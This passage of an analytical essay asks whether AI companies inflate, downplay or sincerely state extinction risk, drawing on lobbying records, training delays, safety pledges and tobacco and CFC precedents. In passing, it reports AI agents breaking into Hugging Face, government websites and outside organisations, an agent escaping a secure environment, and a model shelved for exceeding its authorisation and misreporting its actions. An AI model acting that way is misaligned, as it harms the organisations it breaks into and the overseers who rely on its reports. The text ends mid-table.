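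There is better evidence that the message changes with the audience. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to slow that process. Something similar happened in September, when Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown alarmed traders and the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value over two days. Shares recovered after he and Altman stressed that slowing down would not mean investing less, though Hindustan Times also credits enthusiasm for a new Meta product.

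These statements don't contradict each other, because a company can believe that it must race until everyone has to stop. But the companies told investors mostly about the race and legislators mostly about the need to slow down.

### Private records

Alexander uses Amodei's 2013 conversation to show that the fear came before the business. The conversation was a meeting about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, also took part. The institute's published version is 62 pages long.

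None of the participants had an AI company to promote, so it is hard to see the conversation as marketing. But it was only partly private, since the institute edited the transcript and put it online a few months later. The conversation was also about what a small charity should do, so it isn't evidence of what Amodei would want from a legislature once he had competitors.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made Altman's early messages public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a large research project and added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

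This doesn't fit the inflation account well, because Google was the established company in 2015 and Altman was proposing a newcomer that strict rules might shut out. But he was also seeking the support of a rich man who had been warning the public about AI, and promising to back regulation was a good way to get it. Altman didn't specify in the email what kind of regulation he had in mind. Although he wrote "all", OpenAI was lobbying the European Union for lighter duties by 2022.

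In a January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and head of research, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed. Sutskever's reason for sharing less later was safety, since open research might help an unscrupulous person build a dangerous system. A critic could just as easily read the email as an early plan to shut out competitors. Either way, OpenAI let the public believe it would stay open for longer than Sutskever intended.

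Musk and OpenAI released these emails while fighting each other in court. Musk wanted to show that Altman had betrayed a charity, and OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had wanted control and money. Neither had much reason to look for messages about whether extinction warnings would help with Congress, so the absence of such messages from the well-known emails is weak evidence that none exist.

The New Yorker's reporting from April 2026 bears more directly on motive. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser. In a presentation to executives, as quoted by Alexander, Hedley suggested ways to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, including a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do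 we raise more money? How do we win?"

The presentation is evidence that the idea of slowing down together is much older than Anthropic's listing. OpenAI was far from dominant in 2017, so it had no lead to protect. The rest depends on Hedley's memory alone of a meeting nine years earlier, and he has since campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure itself. If he remembers it correctly, executives at the meeting wanted different things. Alexander writes that Amodei led a safety faction and Brockman a business faction, and that Brockman usually won. A single motive would then not explain everything OpenAI said. The account also doesn't show that Brockman thought the danger was fake, since he could have believed in it and still cared more about winning.

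None of these records comes from the period when the companies were lobbying hardest. A more recent document does, a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, though it concerns legislation rather than anyone's beliefs. The draft, which became public in October 2026, would have let the government act only against imminent disasters. Only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, and it would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical software developer. Critics said this would have cancelled parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had publicly endorsed.

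Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws, and Amodei's November proposals reversed that language. The developer reasonably trusts the version meant for congressional staff more than the one meant for the public, and the draft is some of the best evidence that AI companies downplay the dangers. But a bill has to win votes, so Anthropic may have started with what it thought a Republican Congress would accept, then asked for more after the weaker version embarrassed it.

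### Delays and pauses

Companies can say things they don't believe, so it makes sense to ask what they have given up. An act is a costly signal if it would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. Not every expensive act qualifies, because a company may have a business reason for it.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models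 (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company employed about 5,300 people at the end of September, so the additional employees were about 2 per cent of its staff, though certainly a larger share of the people who can build models.

Anthropic had already told investors about what was probably the same delay. In the October prospectus, it wrote that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. It listed this among the factors that could delay revenue and help its competitors. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable asset, and a company that cared only about money would also want to protect them before spending heavily on new ones. In the November essay, Amodei put more emphasis on alignment and on holding the company to a higher standard.

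Both explanations may be correct, since a thief who took the weights could also remove the safeguards. But a delay with such a good commercial reason is weak evidence of sincere concern about safety. The early disclosure counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because a company that had invented a delay to impress people would probably not describe it as a drawback just before selling shares. The shares rose after the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day.

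Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date. It accepts that a date did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before the listing. The November announcement did include a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

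Six weeks of lost work is equivalent to about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But a company moving twice as fast for a whole year gains far more than it loses in six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more critical of Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude are enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

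A smaller delay in February 2025 came at a worse time for Anthropic. The company was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety team warned that the model might help somebody make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own models, but he postponed the release. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision painful. The delay was short, but he had no essay to promote at the time, and most people would not want to postpone a release while raising money.

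The pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 were mostly reactions to accidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In September it stopped training its most capable models when an agent escaped a secure environment, reached the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. It later decided not to resume training the model involved.

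OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its actions to users.

These pauses are sacrifices, and abandoning a model is a bigger one than starting one late. But OpenAI had strong business reasons to abandon its model. It had to apologise after its agents got into Australian government websites, and Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving the company in two months. Few customers want an agent that does things they haven't authorised and describes its work badly. A company would hold back any faulty product for the same reasons, even if it didn't believe its technology might end humanity. OpenAI also released a different model on 22 September, so it wasn't leaving the market.

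The shelving weakens one version of the claim that AI companies downplay the dangers. OpenAI could have blamed a technical problem, but it said publicly that its model did not reliably stay within its instructions, which describes misalignment, though Jain didn't use the word.

Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, for safety reasons, and that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". An index of semiconductor shares had fallen 29 per cent in about five weeks that summer, and a company might prefer to wait for a better market, so giving up the listing may have been less expensive than it sounds.

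### Safety spending and the dropped pledge

Regular spending should show a company's priorities better than a pause that follows an embarrassment. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July. That looks low for a company whose chief executive sees a one in four chance of disaster, and it supports campaigners who say the firms' spending doesn't match their rhetoric.

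The figure, though, covers a single week that Anthropic chose and uses Anthropic's definition of safety work. Some of the best safety research needs talented people more than chips, while pretraining needs enormous numbers of chips, so safety's share of staff might be quite different. The figure could also overstate the company's concern for safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, and Anthropic would pay for some of it even if nobody there had ever worried about extinction. The September draft of the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending and described the work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns.

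OpenAI's record is another reason to rely on measurements of spending rather than promises. In July 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Anthropic's most important promise lasted longer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it not to train or release models too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause on its own. Under the new version, it would no longer stop for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent".

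Anthropic had made a smaller retreat before. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its safety levels before its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had described the fourth level in less detail than it originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the commitment. The change was in a marked-up document on its website, where few people would have seen it.

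A promise to stop is easy to make when the danger is years away. By 2026 Anthropic's models were much closer to the levels at which stopping might be necessary, and the company was a few months from filing for a listing. Investors would probably have disliked a binding promise to halt the product. Dropping the promise fits both the claim that companies avoid limits on themselves and Amodei's argument against stopping alone, which the new condition follows closely. But if that argument was right in 2026, it was just as right in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it.

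In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and a senior official called Amodei a liar (Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*). The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web. Anthropic was evidently willing to anger a powerful customer over a principle, which was a more convincing sacrifice than any of its delays. But the principle concerned what a government may do with AI, so the episode is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

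Amodei has since promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, and the founders are unusually free to keep that promise. Together they control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't vote to restart a training run that the founders have stopped. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to blame its investors if it dropped this promise too, though it might blame its competitors.

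## Whether both accounts can be true of different firms or periods

In 2026 Anthropic paid to elect candidates who would regulate its industry, and it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. OpenAI backed a bill to shield developers from liability in the same year it called for limits on superintelligence. No single motive explains either record well, so perhaps firms inflate the danger in some circumstances and downplay it in others.

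The simplest possibility is that the two accounts are true of different firms. Anthropic could be exaggerating extinction risk while Nvidia downplays it, each because doing so would help its business. A critic would have to prove each claim separately, since evidence that Nvidia downplays the risk is not evidence that Anthropic exaggerates it.

The same firm might also warn legislators of danger while it leads the market and they are sympathetic, then reassure them once a bill threatens its product. Or it might tell different audiences different things in the same month, as Anthropic arguably did when it spoke to investors about the AI race and to legislators about the need to slow down.

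The hardest combination to detect is a firm that talks up the danger of AI in general while reassuring people about its own models. Amodei did something like this at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'* reports that he also promised Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure everything it releases is "actually safe". A listener could conclude from the two statements that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the safest company to buy it from.

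Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks this kind of message can benefit AI companies even if no law follows. He told the Associated Press that the largest companies can hold back smaller ones by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and cloud providers, "using the safety as the reason". This advantage would not come from regulation, and lobbying records would not show it.

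However, a careful company with careless competitors would say much the same as Amodei did. The combination is more suspicious if a firm never uses its own models as examples of the danger, but both leading firms have used theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* asks readers to take seriously the risks that "do not originate with malicious humans", and its example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. By then the incident was too well known to leave out, but a company trying to direct suspicion elsewhere would be unlikely to use it as the example of such risks.

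### Philip Morris and DuPont

Companies in other industries have changed sides on regulation. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, spent decades disputing that smoking was harmful. Through the 1980s, tobacco companies also denied that nicotine was addictive, partly for legal reasons. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's Tobacco Institute that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company can't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker is addicted.

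Philip Morris also fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the Supreme Court to keep it from regulating cigarettes. In February 2000, the company decided to seek FDA regulation, as Barker (2009) recounts in *Thank You for Regulating*. The Court did not rule until the following month, when it sided with the tobacco companies.

By then the company had good reason to think some regulation would come anyway, although the industry was still resisting it in public. The company had suffered heavy legal losses, public opinion had turned against it, and in 1998 it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. In a 1999 presentation, Philip Morris was already tracking plans to regulate tobacco in Canada, in the European Union and at the World Health Organization, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned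 Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. When President Obama described the law as a step in the fight against tobacco companies, a spokesman for Philip Morris's parent company objected that the company had supported the bill (The Washington Times, 2009). Its main rivals had not supported the bill and said that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share, according to the news report *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the measure "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

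The rivals had a point, because limits on marketing make it harder for any brand to win customers from the leader. Philip Morris had about 51 per cent of the American market, Reynolds less than 30 per cent and Lorillard about 10 per cent, according to CStore Decisions' *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009). The law also exempted cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 from the approval process it created for new ones. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) wrote in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order.

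Philip Morris also worked to weaken the rules it was asking for. Barker describes a slightly earlier version of the bill, which banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, stopped the FDA from raising the buying age above 18, and left any ban on cigarettes to Congress. In 2000 the company's chief lobbyist had told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill any bill that left it exposed to damages claims under state law. Philip Morris was thus seeking an entry barrier and practising corrosive capture in the same statute. OpenAI's support in Illinois for both a reporting duty and a liability shield is slightly similar.

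Barker also reports that Philip Morris publicly criticised two early FDA bills while privately rallying support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. A company's public stance on a bill, whether for or against, can therefore be misleading.

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the science and resisted limits. In 1975 it advertised a promise to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a hazard, but it cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely. In September 1986 it began to support international limits on CFCs and said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal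 Protocol a year later.

Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont expected to profit from the change because it was better placed than its competitors to develop substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs. New evidence seems to have mattered too, since DuPont changed course within 20 days, and its commercial position can't have changed much in that time. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning and that CFCs were probably to blame, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

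Both companies changed position after they came to expect regulation whatever they did and had found a way to make money under it. Philip Morris could help write terms that protected Marlboro. DuPont could sell the substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Market leadership doesn't explain either reversal, because both companies already led their markets while they were resisting. Barker describes a similar change among American railroads in the 1880s, which resisted federal regulation until they saw it was inevitable, then worked to shape it.

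These precedents support only part of what critics say about AI companies. Neither Philip Morris nor DuPont exaggerated the danger of its product. Each understated a real danger, later admitted it, and gained a commercial advantage from the law that followed. If smoking and CFCs are a guide, an AI company could use entirely true warnings to win regulation that protects it from competitors.

The evidence of deceit is also much stronger in the tobacco case. Glantz and colleagues point out that in May 2009 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld a finding that the companies had knowingly made false statements "with intent to deceive". Millions of pages of internal documents supported that finding. The AI companies' private records made public so far contain nothing comparable about extinction risk.

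### Public tone across seven companies

If companies adjust their warnings to suit their interests, firms in similar positions should give similar warnings. The table compares what the heads of seven companies have said. The statements come from different years, so they are a better guide to each firm's general attitude than to its current one.

| Company | Dated statement | Main business | Leading models | Leader's earlier view |
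|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2026: AI could be a risk to all humanity | AI models | Closed | Worried by 2013 |
| OpenAI | Altman, September 2026: AI's progress "calls for extreme care" | AI models | Closed | Worried by early 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, October 2023: the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Advertising, through Google | Closed | Co-founder Shane Legg worried by 2011 |
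| xAI | Musk, February 2025: about a 20 per cent chance of annihilation | AI models | Mostly closed | Worried by 2014 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" | Advertising | Open until recently | Dismissive in 2016 |
| Microsoft | Nadella, June 2023: not at all worried about human-level AI | Software and cloud computing | Mostly closed | Not established |
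| Nvidia | Huang, September 2026: alarm about AI has been excessive | Chips | Open | Not established |

Companies whose main business is selling frontier models warn the most, and companies with other large businesses generally warn less. Google is the exception, because it earns most of its money from advertising but still warns about the dangers. A firm's rank among AI developers explains less about how much it warns. Google was behind OpenAI in 2023, when Hassabis compared the risks of AI with climate change. xAI has usually trailed the leaders, yet Musk's estimate is among the most frightening any chief executive has given. Rules that protect the leader would have helped these two companies least, so their warnings fit poorly with the inflation account.

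Open-weight developers have an obvious reason to reassure people, because fear of AI could lead to limits on open release. That motive fits Nvidia, and it fits Meta through most of its history. It doesn't fit Microsoft, which mostly sells access to closed models and whose chief executive was also unworried. Zuckerberg changed his tone and his policy together in his letter of July 2025, where he acknowledged new safety concerns and added that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release openly. He may have stopped reassuring people because he had less open software to protect. But he would also have become more cautious about open release if he had come to think the models were dangerous.

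The leaders' earlier beliefs match the table best. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Legg were worried before their present companies had much to sell, while Zuckerberg dismissed such worries long before Meta released a large language model. But worried people founded several of these companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of a founder's beliefs from that of running a company that sells only AI.

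Microsoft offers a small test of whether a speaker's beliefs affect what a company says about AI's dangers, because it changed the person who speaks for its AI work. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had written a book about how to contain AI. By November 2025 he was writing on Microsoft's behalf that superintelligence must remain under human control, which was far from Nadella's tone in 2023. This suggests that the speaker's beliefs matter, but Microsoft's commercial position had also changed, because it had renegotiated its contract with OpenAI only weeks earlier and won the freedom to pursue human-level AI by itself. The company also didn't have a single tone before Suleyman arrived, since its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

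Seven companies are too few to settle the question. Suppose four warn and three do not, and some irrelevant trait also belongs to four of the seven. There are 35 ways to choose four companies from seven, so the trait would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the warnings perfectly. A critic who tried ten unrelated traits like this would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The companies aren't independent cases either. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, Amodei worked there, and Microsoft owns part of it.

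Comparing one person over time avoids some of these problems, because his upbringing, temperament and early beliefs stay the same while his circumstances change.

### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post soon after, he called on governments to regulate it. No major legislature was then considering a law on advanced AI. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was not founded until December. Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, led the field in AI.

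The inflation account explains little here, as with Altman's email to Musk that May, because he had no lead over competitors that a law could protect. He didn't always sound solemn about the danger either. In June he remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. ChatGPT was six months old, and senators of both parties said they regretted not regulating social media sooner. OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry and had released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, two months earlier. Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models, though he also said the rules should not slow down start-ups and open-source developers. This moment fits the inflation account better than any other in his career, because his company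 led the market and he proposed licensing to legislators who wanted it.

One exchange at the Senate hearing fits poorly with the claim that Altman exaggerated the danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal read aloud Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman had a chance to frighten the Senate, but he talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and only after that did Altman say he feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later, but before the end of the year he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

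By 8 May 2025, when Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, the politics had reversed. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy regulation and had called the hearing to discuss how America could win the AI race. OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot, but competitors had narrowed its technical lead, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors that January. OpenAI also wanted the government's help to build very large data centres. When Cruz asked about a European-style system in which companies need prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The agency he had proposed two years earlier would have required prior approval, at least for the strongest models.

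Altman's tone changed again in 2026, and the change started before OpenAI's accidents. In April his essay *Our principles* opened with the flourishing that AI could bring and then turned to who would hold power. In June he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything "would be dangerous" and called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face until July, so the break-in may have made Altman more worried, but it can't fully explain the change.

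From September, Altman's warnings became much stronger. On 14 September he wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways (Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026)). People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could gain too much power (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)). Nine days later he told the Security Council that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to slow down, though he also warned against "doomerism".

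In an interview published on 4 October, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks, scams and other misuse, in return for AI's benefits. He would not accept "a serious loss of control to AI", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI's Benefits Are Worth 'Bad Things Happening'* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI were downplaying misalignment, since Altman would then dwell on misuse instead. His answer is closer to what critics such as Sarah Shoker complain about, that talk of existential risk pushes aside harms that are already happening. It also suited a company that sells its models to hundreds of millions of people, because strict rules against misuse would restrict those customers first.

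On 18 November Sam Altman said at a conference in New York that it would be "very bad" if the industry treated the next four years like the last four. He and Greg Brockman also rejected gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, the day before the company was due to list its shares, Altman said he didn't know (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). On 30 November he called for limits on superintelligence and wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (NDTV Profit).

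That autumn, Trump was still hostile to regulation, and at the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But the public was alarmed, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this. The lawsuit came two months after Altman's tone hardened, so it can't have caused the change, although the fear of lawsuits might have contributed.

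OpenAI's competitive position had also weakened. It had put off its own listing and, in September, paused the training of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost". A company that has already slowed down benefits if its competitors must slow down too. The November essay argued for shared standards partly so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. This is a commercial motive for wanting limits, but a company that paused out of fear would have the same motive.

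OpenAI's lead over its competitors doesn't predict what Altman says about regulation. OpenAI was arguably ahead both in May 2023, when he asked for a licensing agency, and in May 2025, when he rejected prior approval. The committee's mood is a better predictor, since he asked for rules when senators wanted them and argued against them when the chairman didn't. That would make him accommodating, which is a different fault from having a settled plan to exaggerate or hide the danger.

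Accommodation doesn't easily explain the autumn of 2026, because President Trump could veto any bill and was calling the danger a hoax. A critic could reply that Altman was addressing voters and the next Congress rather than Trump. The sincerity account fits 2015, 2023 and 2026 fairly well, but it fits May 2025 less well. Altman might have kept his fears to himself that day because he thought the administration would ignore them, or he might have been less afraid. He had called AI the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so neither explanation reflects very well on him.

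### When a theory of switching predicts something

Suppose a critic can decide after each speech whether a company is exaggerating or downplaying the danger. If Altman warns the Senate, the critic can say he wants regulation that keeps out competitors, and if he reassures it, that he wants to avoid oversight. The combined theory fits anything he could have said, so nothing he says is evidence for it.

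This freedom weakens a theory, because a theory earns support only by making predictions that could fail. Suppose one theory assigns equal probability to a warning and a reassurance on each of Altman's four occasions. Whatever sequence occurs, the theory gave it a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. A second theory specifies in advance the conditions under which he will switch, and assigns each prediction a 90 per cent probability. If all four predictions are right, it gave the actual sequence a probability of about 66 per cent, more than ten times as high. If one is wrong, the figure falls to about 7 per cent, barely above the first theory's, and if two are wrong, it falls below 1 per cent.

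The two precedents suggest a testable rule. A developer will resist a binding law until it expects some law to pass anyway and can comply more cheaply than its competitors, and then it will support one. To apply the rule fairly, a critic would need independent evidence for both conditions, such as vote counts and outside estimates of cost, rather than the company's own statements. The rule fits OpenAI's change of position on state laws reasonably well, since that change came after several states had passed or were close to passing them. It poorly explains Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023, when no bill to create one was close to passing.

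Altman's past statements can't confirm the rule, even where they fit it. The four occasions stand out because his tone differed so much between them, and anyone who already knows the sequence can find a condition that changed at the right times. The next Congress, which convenes in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses, will make a federal law more likely without changing what any of the companies sell. A critic who believes that companies switch positions could test the rule by predicting now which ones will do so, and on what kind of bill.

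## What evidence would tell the accounts apart

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. In a book they edited together, he and David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: define the public interest clearly enough that someone could prove the definition wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

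Hardly any allegation passes this test. The editors think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out of the American market for decades, probably comes closest. Even in that case, they find the airlines' action and intent hard to prove.

Defining the public interest is also hard. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By this standard, an agency is captured if industry pressure has moved it away from the statute's purpose. This doesn't help much with frontier AI, because Congress has passed no such statute and critics accuse the companies of trying to shape the one it might pass.

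### What each account leaves unproved

People who think the companies inflate the danger usually can't show that policy has shifted. No federal law yet protects frontier developers from competition, and the main duties in the state laws don't apply to most small firms, so the critics are at most describing an attempt to influence policy.

They also tend to infer intent from who would benefit. Dickinson, for example, argues that regulation concentrates its benefits on a few established firms and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so firms like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That is a good reason to look for capture, but it doesn't prove capture occurred. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

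In a 1987 study, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms. They concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device" and explicitly rejected the possibility that the uneven burden was an innocent by-product. Carpenter and Moss cite the study as an example of drawing vast inferences from statistical correlations. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), they also point out that even when a government does what an industry asked for, it may be because the public and the industry wanted the same thing.

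People who think the companies downplay the danger have better evidence of what the companies did. OpenAI asked for lighter duties in a 2022 paper to European officials, and Anthropic did the same in a 2024 letter about SB 1047. These critics usually lack evidence that the requests were against the public interest. They must show that a stronger rule would have done more good than harm, which depends on how large the danger is, and experts disagree about that. They must also show that the company knew the stronger rule would have been better. A company that opposed a rule because it thought the rule was useless doesn't meet the definition.

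Defenders of the sincerity account have less to prove because they don't allege capture, but they often treat proof that a company believes its claims as enough to clear it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture partly supports them, because it requires a firm to push policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". On a strict reading, an executive who wrongly but honestly believes the public needs fewer AI developers has not engaged in capture, even if the resulting law makes him rich and harms the public as much as it would if he had been lying.

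### What each account predicts

A fair test of the accounts starts with evidence people can observe and compares how strongly each account would have led them to expect it. Commentators often start instead with motive, which nobody can observe directly. When OpenAI published a policy framework in June 2026, most of them asked why the company had written it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

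| Observation | Inflation account | Downplaying account | Sincerity account | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive warns of extinction | Expected | Possible, if the warning is about AI in general | Expected | Not inflation from sincerity |
| The firm would profit from a rule it supports | Expected | Possible | Possible | Hardly |
| The firm asks for audits it already undergoes | Expected | Expected, in place of a regulator | Expected | No |
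| Warnings fade when officials turn against regulation | Expected | Expected | Unexpected | Sincerity from the other two |
| The firm accepts stricter state laws on top of a federal one | Expected | Unexpected | Expected | Downplaying from the other two |
| The firm asks legislators to cover smaller rivals | Expected | Unexpected | Possible, if those rivals have dangerous models | Mostly |
| The firm lobbies for a power to block its own models | Possible, if it expects rivals to fail more often | Unexpected | Expected | Partly |
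| The firm conceals incidents involving its own models | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected | Mostly |
| Private estimates of the danger are lower than public ones | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Yes |
| Private estimates are higher than public ones | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected | Yes |

The best evidence would be a company's private estimates of the danger, which outsiders rarely see. Critics most often quote chief executives warning that AI could kill everyone, but these statements are nearly useless for deciding whether the executives mean what they say.

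Even the better observations can have other explanations. LawAI says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to European regulators, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. This looks like concealment, but LawAI thinks the silence may be due at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the EU's AI Act requires companies to report. To establish concealment, a critic would need to know what OpenAI's lawyers advised and whether the company reported comparable incidents that made it look good.

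### An example with assumed numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an observation should change someone's beliefs. The new probability of each account is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of the observation if that account were true, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the accounts add up to 100 per cent. Every input in this example is assumed, and the three accounts start out equally likely.

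| | Inflation | Downplaying | Sincerity |
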